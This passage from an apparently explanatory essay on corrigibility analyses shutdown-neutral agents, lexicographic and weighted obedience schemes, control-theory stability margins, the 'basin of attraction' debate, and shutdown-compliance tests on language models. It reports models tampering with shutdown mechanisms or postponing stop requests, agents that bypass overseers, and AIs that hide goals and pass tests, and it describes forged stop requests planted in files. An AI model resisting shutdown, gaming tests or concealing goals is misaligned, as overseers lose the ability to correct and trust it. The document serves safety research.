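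In one of Cullen and colleagues' prompts, the agent can collect a coin worth 2, or press the button and collect a coin worth 4. A perfectly neutral agent chooses each option half the time and collects 3 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 4. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51. Thorstad points out that the loss from neutrality has no upper limit, though with two lengths it never exceeds half of what the agent could have collected. He calls this loss a safety tax and thinks developers may accept it needlessly, because he finds the arguments that agents will resist shutdown weak. His own remedy relies on agents that care about human wishes, and he gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks.

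Thornley had anticipated the comparison with a similar case, in which a shady character offers to protect your car for $10. Refusing is a mistake because you would rather pay and keep your windshield than refuse and lose it. The neutral agent has no such preference between a long trajectory and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own preferences. This answers the charge that the agent is irrational, but not that its behavior is bad for its users, who may well care how long it runs.

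Thornley has a better answer to the objection that neutrality sacrifices too much. The coin tosses occur when the agent knows exactly how long each trajectory will be. In the wider world, a neutral agent doesn't know this and can still plan ahead. Given a choice between $1 now and $3 later if it is still running, it scores the options at 2 and 3 under Neutrality+ and waits for the $3. It can also use resources to avoid being hit by a car, because Thornley counts length only up to a shutdown signal, and a wrecked robot has not received one. Neutrality therefore mostly sacrifices the benefits of actions that help by changing when the signal comes, and a corrigible agent has to give up many of those actions anyway.

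It doesn't have to give up all of them, as another of Thornley's examples shows. An agent can earn its user $1 by honest work or $2 by theft, and it earns another $100 if it is still running afterwards. Theft makes an early shutdown 99% likely, while honest work makes it 1% likely. Honest work therefore earns the user $100 on average and theft earns $3. But theft pays a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so the neutral agent steals, making an early shutdown likely without wanting one.

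Thornley accepts this as a drawback but replies that the agent at least lets people shut it down. They can then retrain it to count theft as a loss, and repeat this for each new kind of recklessness they find. This plan is reasonable if the harm is like a $2 theft, which people can notice and put right, but retraining comes too late if the first reckless act does permanent damage.

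## Ranking obedience above the task

Thornley's neutral agent steals when theft yields slightly more for every possible lifespan, because its preferences put nothing ahead of the task. A designer could instead rank obedience above the task, so that no amount of success at the task makes up for disobeying. These preferences are called lexicographic, after the way a dictionary orders words. The agent compares two options by their scores on the top objective and considers the next objective only if those scores are equal.

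Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that obeying shutdown instructions must rank above any amount of task value. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 25 to the agent's utility for obeying the human, whether she tells it to shut down or stay on. If each task is worth 10, the agent won't disobey to finish one or two tasks, but it will disobey to finish three, which are worth 30. Any finite bonus fails once enough tasks are waiting. An infinite bonus also fails, because infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 2, so the agent can't tell a good obedient plan from a poor one.

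A lexicographic agent avoids both problems by scoring obedience and the task separately, with obedience ranked first. Ordinary utilities have the Archimedean property, meaning that enough copies of a small gain outweigh any large one. Lexicographic preferences lack this property, so no number of finished tasks outweighs one act of disobedience.

Benavoli and colleagues would build the top objective into the agent and let it learn only the task. Which shutdown setting the human wants depends on what she has just said, and that dependence is hard to learn from examples of her choices. If the examples leave out her instruction, the agent learns to prefer whichever was more common, shutting down or staying on, and pursues it regardless of what she says.

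The language models of 2025 did not reliably rank obedience above the task. Developers intend the system prompt to take precedence over the user's message, but in an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, which Benavoli and colleagues describe, most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than in the user's message.

### Ties that noise breaks

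A lexicographic agent that ranks obedience first considers its task only when its options tie exactly on obedience. Suppose two plans both have a true obedience score of 1, but the first is worth 10 on the task and the second is worth 2. If the agent estimates their obedience scores as 0.9998 and 0.9999, it picks the second plan. With any continuous error in the estimates, exact ties practically never happen, so the agent practically never considers the task. Given a hundred equally obedient plans and independent errors from the same distribution, it would pick the most useful plan 1% of the time.

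Perfect estimates don't solve this if the top objective concerns uncertain consequences. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot whose highest rule is not to kill. Driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident, so the robot may refuse to take the car to fetch a coffee. Similarly, an agent whose top objective is to keep its off switch working could never start work, because it could always inspect the switch once more to raise the probability that it works, say from 99.9998% to 99.9999%.

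Benavoli and colleagues reply that shutdown is an easier case, because "shut down when told" is a clear instruction and people can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a pilot ready when the autopilot is switched off. When they add human error to their model, they assume it affects only the task, since a shutdown instruction is simple enough for people to get right.

That is reasonable if the top score depends only on what the human said and whether the agent sets itself to on or off. All plans with the same setting then tie exactly, even if the agent has misheard the human, though it will obey the misheard instruction however much that harms the task. The ties disappear if the score also depends on anything that varies from plan to plan, such as whether the switch will still work next week.

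Treating small safety differences as ties is an obvious remedy, but it can leave the agent with no best plan. Suppose the agent ignores safety differences below 0.01 and has three plans, with safety scores of 1.000, 0.993 and 0.986 and task values of 1, 2 and 3. It prefers the second plan to the first and the third to the second, because the safety differences are too small to count and the task values are higher. It also prefers the first to the third, because their safety scores differ by 0.014. These preferences form a cycle, so every plan is worse than one of the others.

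### Nayebi's five objectives

Finite weights avoid the problem with ties. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), the agent scores each course of action on five objectives, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds up the results. The weights α₁ to α₅ decrease from the top objective to the bottom one. The table includes example weights.

| Objective | Score | Example weight |
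|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for the human's answer, −1 for acting or switching off unasked | 40 |
| Switch access | 0 if the chance that the off switch works is unchanged, down to −1 | 30 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 20 |
| Low impact | 0 if a set of side measures is unchanged, down to −1 | 10 |
| Task | the human's utility, between −B and B | 1 |

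The agent measures impact against what it expects would have happened if it had done nothing. The side measures can include whether the switch is within reach and whether the agent's objectives are unchanged.

The scheme Nayebi calls lexicographic is an ordinary weighted sum that works like a ranking because every score has a limited range. With B = 1, an agent that waits scores at least 40 − 20 − 10 − 1 = 9, even if it lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at the task. An agent that acts unasked scores at most −40 + 20 + 1 = −19, so waiting leads by at least 28.

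The same comparison for the other possible failures gives three margins:

- Waiting leads acting or switching off unasked by at least M₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅, which is 28.
- Telling the truth leads lying by at least M₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅, which is also 28.
- Having no impact leads having some by at least M₃ = |c_min|α₄ − 2Bα₅, which is 8 if c_min = −1.

Here c_min is the score for the smallest nonzero impact, so c_min = −1 means that impact is all or nothing. The proof needs no separate margin for switch access because it assumes that an agent that waits leaves the switch alone. If all three margins are positive, the best policy in a one-round game is always to wait, tell the truth and have no impact, and to pursue the task only within those limits.

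This result doesn't depend on how reliable the human is. If Neth's Rob had these weights, and the hotel's value were rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, he would ask even if he thought Alice's answers were random. The surprising effects of partial information that Garber and colleagues found also disappear, because the agent gets its 40 for waiting regardless of what either side knows.

### Trade-offs under finite weights

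In a January 2026 talk, Nayebi objected to earlier proposals because an unrestricted task reward can outweigh any finite penalty. The five objectives have the same problem unless the designer caps the task reward. With the example weights, M₃ is 10 − 2B, so the guarantee on impact fails if the task can be worth 5 or more. M₁ and M₂ are both 30 − 2B, so the guarantees on deference and honesty fail at 15 or more.

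Nayebi also proves that no single reward function can make an agent corrigible in every environment where the agent can permanently replace its reward with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward. A weighted sum is still a single number, so it would be vulnerable too. Nayebi's positive theorems avoid the problem by limiting the size of every reward.

Small impacts are harder to rule out. If the mildest impact scores −0.1, then M₃ is 1 − 2 = −1, and the agent may accept a little impact for a large gain on the task. With these weights, the guarantee holds only if every non-zero impact scores worse than −0.2. But the impact score is an average over the agent's beliefs, so it can be very close to zero.

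In the version published in February 2026, Nayebi suggests two remedies. One is to round every impact up to a whole number of steps, so that even the slightest impact receives a full step of penalty. This restores the margin but makes the agent sensitive to tiny errors again, because a harmless plan with an estimated impact of 0.0001 also receives a full step of penalty. The other is to ignore impacts below a threshold. The agent then tolerates small errors near zero, but an impact just above the threshold has a tiny penalty, so a task gain can still outweigh it.

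The proof assumes that the agent can always send some truthful message that leads to an impact score of zero, but it is unclear whether a useful agent can have no impact. An approved action will often change something on the list of side measures. Since low impact ranks above the task, the agent would then have a reason to choose true statements that persuade the human not to approve the action.

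### The one-step theorem

Nayebi's second theorem allows for errors. It uses two measures of error:

- ε_model is the largest difference, over all possible histories of the game, between the agent's learned total and the true one.
- ε_ctrl is the amount by which the agent's policy falls short of the best policy, measured by the true total.

A failure means that the agent acts or switches off unasked, lies, or has some impact. The theorem says that

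Pr(failure) ≤ C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model), where C = 1/M₁ + 1/M₂ + 1/M₃.

For the example weights, C = 1/28 + 1/28 + 1/8, or about 0.196. If the agent learns each objective to within 0.01, the errors can add up to 0.01 × (40 + 30 + 20 + 10 + 1) = 1.01. Even with ε_ctrl at zero, the bound is then 0.196 × 4 × 1.01, or about 79%.

Making all the weights larger doesn't help. Multiplying them by 1,000 multiplies both the margins and the errors by 1,000, so the bound is still 79%. Changing their proportions lowers the bound to about 54% at best, with almost no weight on the task. To get the bound down to 1% with the example weights, the agent would have to learn every objective to within about 0.00013.

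The actual risk can be much lower than the bound. By the earlier margin lemma, an agent that plans perfectly with its learned scores won't fail if it misjudges each total by less than 4, half the smallest margin. Its totals are off by at most 1.01, so it never fails, and it still wouldn't if it learned each objective only to within 0.039. The bound is loose partly because ε_ctrl already measures the shortfall on the true objectives, including any shortfall caused by learning them wrongly. The proof then adds the model error on top, although C × ε_ctrl alone would have been a valid bound.

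A more serious problem is how the error of 0.01 is measured. Nayebi says in the abstract that the guarantee covers objectives learned to a small mean-squared error, but the theorem limits the largest error on any history, which is much stricter. A lie detector that mistakes a lie for the truth in one message out of 10,000 and is otherwise perfect has a mean-squared error of only 0.0004. But that mistake changes the truthfulness score from −1 to +1, which adds 40 to the agent's total, more than the margin of 28. An agent that searches for the message with the highest learned score is also likely to find the rare lies that the detector misses.

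### Corrigible but harmful

A corrigible agent can still do harm. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent, using an example in which an action is worth −2, being switched off is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The corrigible agent waits, tells the truth, gets approval and takes the harmful action.

To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes that the human is vigilant: she always refuses approval when shutdown looks better given the information she has. But an approval prompt can hide the harm, as in Hossain and colleagues' study, so even a vigilant human may not be enough protection. Weights that rank obedience above the task can make an agent ask for approval even when the human's answers are poor, but the outcome still depends on those answers, and asking every time has its own drawbacks.

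### Many rounds

Nayebi's third theorem extends the guarantee to a game of T rounds in which the agent discounts the future by a factor γ, so a reward k rounds away counts γᵏ times as much as one now. In reinforcement learning, γ is often 0.9 or more.

The theorem requires each of the three margins to exceed 2B_max × γ/(1 − γ), where B_max is the sum of the first four weights plus Bα₅. This is possible only for an extremely short-sighted agent:

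1. M₃ is always less than α₄.
2. The first three weights are all larger than α₄, so B_max is more than 4α₄.
3. The condition therefore requires α₄ to be more than 8α₄ × γ/(1 − γ).
4. This holds only if γ is below 1/9.

Taking all three margins into account lowers the limit to 1/11, and with the example weights it is about 0.04. The condition is the same in the November 2025 revision and the version published in February 2026.

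An appendix to Nayebi puts the limit on γ at 1/3 when c_min = −1, reasoning that a designer can raise α₄ to meet the condition. But the three weights above α₄ have to rise with it, and so does B_max. For larger γ, the appendix recommends clipping the rewards to a smaller range, but this can't help once γ reaches 1/2. A margin is the difference between two rewards in the same round, so it can't exceed the range of the rewards, and at γ = 1/2 the theorem's allowance for the future is at least as large as that range.

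The bound on failure is also very weak over many rounds. It grows in proportion to the agent's errors, but those errors are multiplied by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term per round. If γ is below 1/11, this factor is more than 11^(T−1) for T rounds, which exceeds two billion when T is ten. The factor is this large because failures in late rounds barely affect the discounted total, so an agent that is very slightly short of optimal could still fail in all of them.

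Two further clauses of the theorem say little:

- One limits how far human control can erode, on a meter that runs from 0 to 1. For an agent that never fails, the bound on the chance that the meter passes 0.9 within ten rounds is 96%.
- The other promises a net benefit to the human if g, the lowest expected task utility in any round without a failure, is at least B. But B is the highest the task utility can be, so g can only equal it. In that case the clause allows no error at all.

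The net-benefit clause is easy to repair. It compares the agent with immediate shutdown and allows shutdown to be worth as much as B. If shutdown is worth 0, as in the original off-switch game, the same argument works whenever g is positive and failures are rare enough.

Soares and colleagues require an agent's successors to be corrigible too. Nayebi's theorem includes this only because Nayebi stipulates that every agent the system creates inherits the same five objectives. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent that someone has tampered with will ever misbehave, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem. Nayebi instead proposes repeated checks over a limited number of steps. The test in the proof passes an agent if its measured violation rate is below 25%, so an agent that broke the rules in 10% of runs would usually pass.

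### Weights for a far-sighted agent

The limit on γ comes from the way the proof treats the future. It allows for the possibility that a single unsafe step improves the agent's score on all five objectives in every later round. But an agent that behaves safely from now on already gets full marks on the first four, so the only thing an unsafe step can improve later is the task. That is worth at most 2Bα₅ per round. An agent with exact scores that plans perfectly will therefore never take an unsafe step if

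|c_min|α₄ > 2Bα₅/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.99, B = 1 and c_min = −1, the weight on low impact must be more than 200 times the weight on the task. That ratio is demanding, but a designer can choose it, whereas no weights satisfy the original condition at γ = 0.99.

The new condition assumes that a safe course is always available and that the agent keeps its full score after a shutdown. Nayebi doesn't specify what the first four objectives are worth after a shutdown. If deference is then worth 0 and γ = 0.99, being shut down loses the agent 99α₁ in future rewards for waiting, while acting unasked once loses it only 2α₁. An agent with nothing safer to propose will therefore bypass the human once the chance that she refuses its current proposal exceeds about 2%. Raising α₁ doesn't change this threshold, because it scales both losses equally. The agent avoids correction to keep its rewards for deferring.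 Giving it the same α₁ in every round after a shutdown removes this incentive, much as Armstrong's compensatory reward does.

With that reward in place, deference can hold despite any error in the other four objectives. Whether the agent waited is a fact about its own move, so engineers can program the deference score exactly instead of training it. If the other four scores are completely wrong but stay within their ranges, they can make acting look better than waiting by at most 30 + 2 × 20 + 10 + 2 = 82 in a single round with the example weights. Acting unasked loses 2α₁, so any deference weight above 41 makes the agent wait. The example's weight of 40 is slightly too low. For an agent with γ = 0.99, the other scores can add up to 82/(1 − γ) = 8,200 over time, so deference needs a weight above 4,100.

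Honesty doesn't get the same protection, because an agent usually has to judge whether a message is true, and that learned judgement can be wrong. An agent with these weights would always ask before acting, but it might describe its proposal falsely.

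## Stability margins from control engineering

Oversight usually lasts for many rounds, and an error left over from one round can grow in the next. Control engineers have studied this problem for decades in feedback systems, which measure how far something is from where it should be and use the measurement to push it back. A thermostat does this with a room's temperature, and an autopilot does it with an aircraft's heading.

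Suppose someone adjusts a shower every few seconds and each time removes half of the remaining error. The water is 8 degrees too cold, then 4, then 2. The strength of the correction, called the gain, is 0.5. If the tap is three times as strong as the person thinks, the first adjustment overshoots and takes the water from 8 degrees too cold to 4 degrees too hot. At four times the expected strength, the water swings between 8 degrees too cold and 8 degrees too hot forever. Beyond that, the swings grow and the loop is unstable. MIT's *Stability Margins* defines the gain margin as the factor by which the gain can increase before the system becomes unstable, which is 4 for the shower.

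Delay can also make a loop unstable. With her original gain, the temperature still settles if she reacts to a reading one or two turns old, but the swings grow if the reading is three turns old. Engineers express this tolerance as an angle called the phase margin. A full swing is 360°, so a correction that arrives half a swing (180°) late pushes the wrong way. The phase margin is the extra lag that brings the total lag to 180° at the frequency where a disturbance comes back around the loop at its original size. The shower's phase margin is about 75°, and each turn of delay uses up 29° of it.

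### Optimal controllers without margins

By the 1970s, many control theorists had lost interest in margins and were looking for optimal controllers. One such controller, the linear-quadratic (LQ) regulator, minimises the sum of the squared errors and squared control effort in a system that responds in proportion to its inputs. The basic version has access to the full state, which is every quantity that affects what the system does next.

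These regulators turned out to be robust, although the cost has no term for robustness. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recount that P. K. Wong, a master's student at MIT, proved in 1975 that they stay stable when the gain in each control channel falls by up to half or rises by any amount, even if all the channels change at once. In 1977, Safonov and Michael Athans extended the result to delays, showing that each channel can tolerate a phase shift of up to 60°.

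Few real controllers have access to the full state. An aircraft's instruments measure some quantities, with noise, and a Kalman filter estimates the rest. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control combines the best estimator with the best regulator, which is optimal if the model is right. Early attempts to use LQG control were disappointing. In simulations of moderately rough seas, an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly.

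Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, explained why such things could happen. The abstract reads, in full, "There are none." Doyle's proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one input and one measurement:

1. The designer chooses q, the weight on errors relative to control effort, and σ, the assumed strength of random disturbances.
2. The optimal regulator's gain is then f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the optimal estimator's gain is d = 2 + √(4 + σ).
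3. The real system responds m times as strongly as the model assumes, where m should be 1.
4. The loop can be stable only if 1 + (1 − m)df is positive, so m must be below 1 + 1/(df).

With q and σ both equal to 1, the loop is stable only if the true gain is between 92% and 106% of the modelled one. If the regulator had access to the full state of the same system, any true gain above 47% of the modelled one would keep the loop stable. With q and σ both at 10,000, the loop with the estimator becomes unstable if the true gain is 0.01% higher than the modelled one.

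Engineers had often raised these settings, believing this made their designs less sensitive to errors. Doyle suggested instead designing the estimator for certain fictitious noises, so that it is no longer optimal but the loop has more margin. Giving an off-switch agent a wider prior than its evidence warrants is a similar tradeoff. In Doyle's example, though, assuming more noise of the wrong kind reduces the margin.

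Safonov and Fan's history describes two later findings that also bear on oversight. Engineers used to check a system with several feedback loops one loop at a time. In 1979, Doyle gave an example in which this method misses the danger of several gains changing together. A year later, studies at MIT found that the standard adaptive controllers, which adjust themselves while they run, had almost no robustness.

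### Designing for the worst error

If optimality doesn't provide a margin, the designer has to build one in. The main tool is the small-gain theorem. Safonov and Fan say that in 1975 most engineers still regarded it as an exotic plaything for specialists in nonlinear systems. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese derive robustness conditions directly from it in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*.

The method treats the real system as two parts that feed into each other, the nominal loop and the model error. The gain of each part is now the largest factor by which it can magnify any signal. If both parts are stable and the product of their gains, g, is less than 1, the whole system is stable:

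1. A disturbance of size 1 enters the loop.
2. After one trip around, its size is at most g, and after n trips it is at most gⁿ.
3. All the trips together add up to at most 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1/(1 − g).
4. That total is finite, so the disturbance can't grow without limit.

The designer needs to know only the maximum size of the model error, not its form. In the shower example, the nominal loop feeds back the effect of an error in the tap's strength with a gain of 1. The shower is therefore stable for any error smaller than 100% of the tap's modelled effect, even if the error varies over time or acts with a delay. This limit is stricter than necessary if the only error is that the tap is too strong, since the shower would stay stable with a tap almost four times as strong as modelled.

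H-infinity design, which George Zames introduced to control engineering in 1981, chooses the controller that minimises the nominal loop's H-infinity norm, which is its largest gain at any frequency. If the designer gets that gain down to γ, the system is stable for every model error with a gain below 1/γ. LQG minimises the average cost under one model, whereas H-infinity design guards against the worst error in a set, as worst-case decision rules do for an agent that is unsure of people's preferences.

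The guarantee can be very conservative because it covers every error of a given size, including ones the designer could rule out. Engineers later made it less conservative by specifying where in the system each error enters. Similarly, the margin lemma was too strict about Rob's prior because it allowed for combinations of errors that a wrong prior can't produce.

### What carries over to oversight

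An off-switch agent resembles an LQG controller. It estimates something it can't observe, the human's utility, from a noisy signal, and then does what is best given the estimate. Doyle's theorem doesn't apply to it, because the off-switch game is not a linear control problem. But an off-switch agent can likewise be optimal for the nominal model and still fail when that model is slightly wrong. For example, an error rate of 1.2% is enough to stop Neth's confident Rob from asking. Designers of off-switch agents have to work out the margin for each design, as designers of LQG controllers do.

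Control engineering assumes that the loop stays closed. That holds for a submarine, which can't ignore its rudder, but it doesn't carry over to an agent that can decide to bypass its overseer. In a control system, the gain depends on the equipment and might be 10% or 20% lower than expected. The overseer's gain drops straight to zero when the agent's Δ turns negative. Even the full-state regulator in Doyle's example can't tolerate that loss, because it needs at least 47% of the expected gain.

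An overseen agent therefore needs two margins. The first, the margin of Δ, is how much error the agent can tolerate before it stops accepting corrections. The second, which is the one control engineering can help calculate, is how much the overseer can err before her corrections no longer keep the agent on course.

### A broad basin of attraction

The second margin is central to a long dispute about whether corrigibility has to be exactly right. In the post *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) argued that it doesn't, because corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a system moves towards the same end state, as rain falling anywhere in a valley runs into the same river.

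Most agents prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so a mistake in those preferences persists. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knows these only roughly, it knows that she wants the approximation to improve. An agent that starts close enough will therefore help her correct the remaining errors. Christiano likens this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam that one could fall off at any moment.

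Unlike the agent in the off-switch game, Christiano's agent acts on the overseer's short-term preferences, one of which is that it should turn off when she presses the button. It doesn't treat the press as evidence about anything else, so the threshold ε* doesn't apply to it. It does have to predict that she would object to being deceived or disobeyed, but Christiano thinks this is fairly easy and gets easier as agents get smarter.

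Christiano makes no such claim for an agent that is corrigible only because obedience serves long-term values it shares with the overseer. He writes that a slight difference in values would make the two adversaries, and that the same can happen in CIRL if the agent has the wrong model of the human. Carey's sign error is an example. Christiano also grants that an agent that learns to be corrigible can fail on unfamiliar inputs, and that some small changes to a mind would push it out of the basin.

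### A toy loop

A toy loop with invented numbers shows what the claim requires. Let x be an agent's deviation from perfect corrigibility, where 0 means no deviation and 1 means nobody can influence the agent any more. Each round, x grows by a factor of 1.2 as the agent learns and changes. The overseer then removes 30% of it, so x shrinks to 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 times its previous value.

Now suppose that with probability ε a correction has the wrong sign and adds 30%. On average, x is multiplied by

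1.2 × (1 − 0.3(1 − 2ε)),

which is less than 1 if ε is below 22%. (Between 22% and 28%, x still shrinks in a typical run, but a few runs grow so much that the average rises.) If the overseer misses a problem and does nothing, this does half as much damage as a correction with the wrong sign, so the loop can bear misses in up to 44% of rounds. The speed of change matters too. If x grew by more than 43% a round, corrections of 30% couldn't keep up even if they were all correct.

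This basin has no edge, because the overseer removes the same share of x however large it is. That seems too generous, since an agent that is further from corrigible is presumably harder to correct. Suppose that corrections weaken linearly to nothing as x reaches 1, so that the overseer removes a share of 0.3(1 − x). Then even with ε = 0, only deviations below 0.44 shrink, and mistakes make the basin smaller:

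| Corrections with the wrong sign | Deviations that shrink on average |
|---|---|
| 0% | below 0.44 |
| 10% | below 0.31 |
| 20% | below 0.07 |
| 22.2% or more | none |

A single correction with the wrong sign can push an agent near the edge out of the basin. With ε at 10%, an agent at x = 0.30 is just inside, but one such correction takes it to 0.44, where even a correction with the right sign reduces x by only 0.3%.

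Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect small deviations to shrink, but it doesn't establish how large a deviation can be before this stops being true. A feedback loop can be stable near zero deviation and still have a narrow basin of attraction.

### The debate over the basin

Some critics doubt that anyone can say where the bottom of the basin is. Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, argued that outside a few simple examples, strong corrigibility requires working out what humans value, and that this matters more as the AI becomes more powerful. Christiano replied that if there is a useful concept of corrigibility, nobody has defined it precisely yet, and that there was no training method he believed would ensure it.

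Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, pointed out that the overseer's own values may be distorted, for example by an ideology or a preference for advisers who agree with her. A corrigible agent would then help her reach the wrong outcome, unless human values have a broad basin of attraction of their own. If they do, Wei Dai adds, an AI that pursued human values directly could also tolerate small errors, and corrigibility would lose much of its advantage. One commenter guessed that the basin is wide in some dimensions and very narrow in others. Another argued that corrigibility at least avoids locking in a wrong guess, but Wei Dai thought an overseer with bad habits of thought could lock one in anyway.

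The overseer in the toy loop sees all of x, but Jeremy Gillen (2025) argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that real developers don't. He compares them to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but must promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Leaks and drag show up on the lake and are easy to fix. Most of the work is calculating how the ocean will affect the ship in ways the lake doesn't, which requires a theory of ships.

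For AI, the storm is the period after an agent has run large research projects, improved itself and thought hard about what it is trying to do. Gillen expects this to reveal goals that no earlier test could detect. He gives human examples, such as a habit that keeps your parents happy but that you find you don't endorse once you examine it. Developers lack the theory to predict such changes. They can easily train against the bad behaviour they see, but this may remove either the cause or only the evidence.

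A small addition to the toy loop shows why this would matter. Suppose x starts with a visible part of 0.1 and a hidden part of 0.001, and the overseer removes 30% of the visible part each round. The total falls by nearly four fifths over the first 13 rounds. It then starts to rise, and passes 1 in round 38. The visible part shrinks the whole time, so an overseer who measures only that sees steady progress. (All of this depends on the hidden part growing. If it stayed at 0.001, it would do no harm.)

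Christiano had already answered some of this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argues that current methods don't require a drastic leap from weak systems to strong ones, because developers can keep training as capability rises. He prefers the analogy of animal breeding. He thinks people bred for friendliness and corrigibility would quite likely have both, and that careful breeding would break down only far beyond present human abilities. He also gives little weight to the failure of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, to find a formula for corrigibility, since so few people have worked on the problem.

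Continuous training helps in the toy loop because it allows less growth between corrections, but it doesn't help with the hidden part. Christiano concedes that above some level of capability, AIs with a wide range of motives would behave well in training to preserve their influence. Gillen therefore expects little from slow, continuous training. By the time an agent discovers it would rather not be corrigible, it may be able to recognise a test and pass it.

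The best reply to Gillen came from a commenter who asked why there could not be a middle stage, in which the AI begins to notice a problem in itself and reports it while it still wants to. Another comment noted that people who lose their religion often do so in stages. Gillen granted that this could happen but thought most such changes would be quick. He also agreed that better tools for inspecting AI systems improve the odds somewhat, but he expected the benefit to level off soon.

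His argument has changed some minds. In *CAST* (2024), Max Harms proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, partly because an almost-corrigible AI should help people make it fully corrigible. Harms now accepts that the basin metaphor hides a difficulty, since a small change to a mind can make a large change to its corrigibility. Seth Herd, who had also been fairly optimistic, now thinks there isn't much of a basin, but that fairly minor improvements in technique might still be enough.

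Gillen seems right that a shrinking list of visible faults is poor evidence about the hidden ones. His estimate that the approach is "near guaranteed to fail" is much harder to assess. He reached it by imagining many ways a mind could pass every test and still go wrong, and he admits that this could overestimate the risk by turning up very implausible flaws.

### Shutdown tests on language models

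Nobody has measured a basin in a real system, but experiments show how much a language model's compliance changes when the instruction changes slightly. In Schlatter and colleagues' experiment, some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, and moving the instruction to the system prompt changed compliance.

Biyani and colleagues ran 63,000 tests on seven models. They took 50 tasks or sessions from each of SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and SWE-chat (recordings of developers working with an AI). At each of ten points in every task or session, they tried six differently worded requests to stop.

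In the main tests, a model could check a signature to confirm that a request was genuine. In others, the request was plain text with nothing to check. The researchers also hid forged requests in files and query results that the models read while working, where the right response was to carry on. These are the results on Terminal-Bench:

| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no check | Stopped by a forged request |
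|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 always complied when it could check the request, and ignored it almost a quarter of the time when it couldn't. Ignoring unverified requests isn't necessarily a fault, because a model that obeys every unsigned request is easy to stop with a forged one, as the results for Gemini show. A more reliable signal made most models both safer and easier to interpret.

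Wording also had a large effect. Without the signature check, models failed to comply with 31.1% of requests that cited a nearly exhausted token budget, but only 3.1% of those that cited an emergency halt by a human overseer. Some models treated the budget warning as a reason to finish quickly. With the check, Qwen ignored or put off 18.2% of plain requests to stop in the SWE-chat sessions, three times its average in those sessions.

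The effect of timing depended on the task. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% for the earliest interruptions to 1.2% for the latest, and more of the models that carried on said they were nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's non-compliance fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mainly because it was less likely to call a late request suspicious.

In the SWE-chat sessions, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. Some of these were probably slips, since in 18.5% of all non-compliant responses in those sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

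These rates may be too low if models behave better when they suspect a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The benchmark tasks scored above 0.9 even before the request to stop. The SWE-chat sessions scored 0.43 before the request and 0.79 after it, so the request itself was a strong clue. But transcripts of real use averaged 0.81, so the SWE-chat tests looked no more artificial to these judges than real use did. That is reassuring about the design of the tests, though the models being tested may notice different things than the judges did.

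Models complied less often on Terminal-Bench than in the SWE-chat sessions, although the Terminal-Bench tasks were easier to recognise as tests. Recognising a test therefore can't be the main cause of the differences between settings, but it could still lower the rates in all of them. The tests begin only after someone asks the model to stop, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to ask would get a perfect score.

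## Bayesian agents that doubt the human's answer

The earlier formula for Δ assumes the agent knows the human's error rate ε, but a real agent would have to estimate it. A Bayesian agent handles doubt about ε the same way it handles doubt about U. It gives ε a prior, updates that prior on evidence, and picks the option with the highest expected utility.

For a single decision, the prior over ε matters less than one might hope. Since Δ = min(G, L) − ε(G + L) is a straight line in ε, averaging it over several possible error rates gives the same result as using their average. If ε is independent of U, then

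Δ = min(G, L) − E[ε](G + L),

and only the mean of the prior counts. Suppose Neth's confident Rob is 95% sure that Alice never makes a mistake, but thinks there is a 5% chance that she is wrong 30% of the time. The mean is 1.5%, so Δ is 0.5 − 0.015 × 41 = −0.115. Rob books without asking, although he is almost certain that her answer would be right.

Keeping an open mind about Alice makes this worse. If Rob considers every error rate from 0 to 50% equally likely, the mean is 25%, about twenty times what he can tolerate. Russell's doubtful Rob would still ask, with a Δ of 1.5. (If Alice's reliability depends on how much is at stake, Rob has to weight her mistakes by their size, as in the earlier formula for uneven errors.)

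### How Rob reads a refusal

Suppose Rob asks anyway and Alice says no. Either the hotel is bad and she is right, or it is good and she has made a mistake. Rob's prior is that good hotels are nine times as common as bad ones, so he has to take the second explanation seriously even if her error rate is small.

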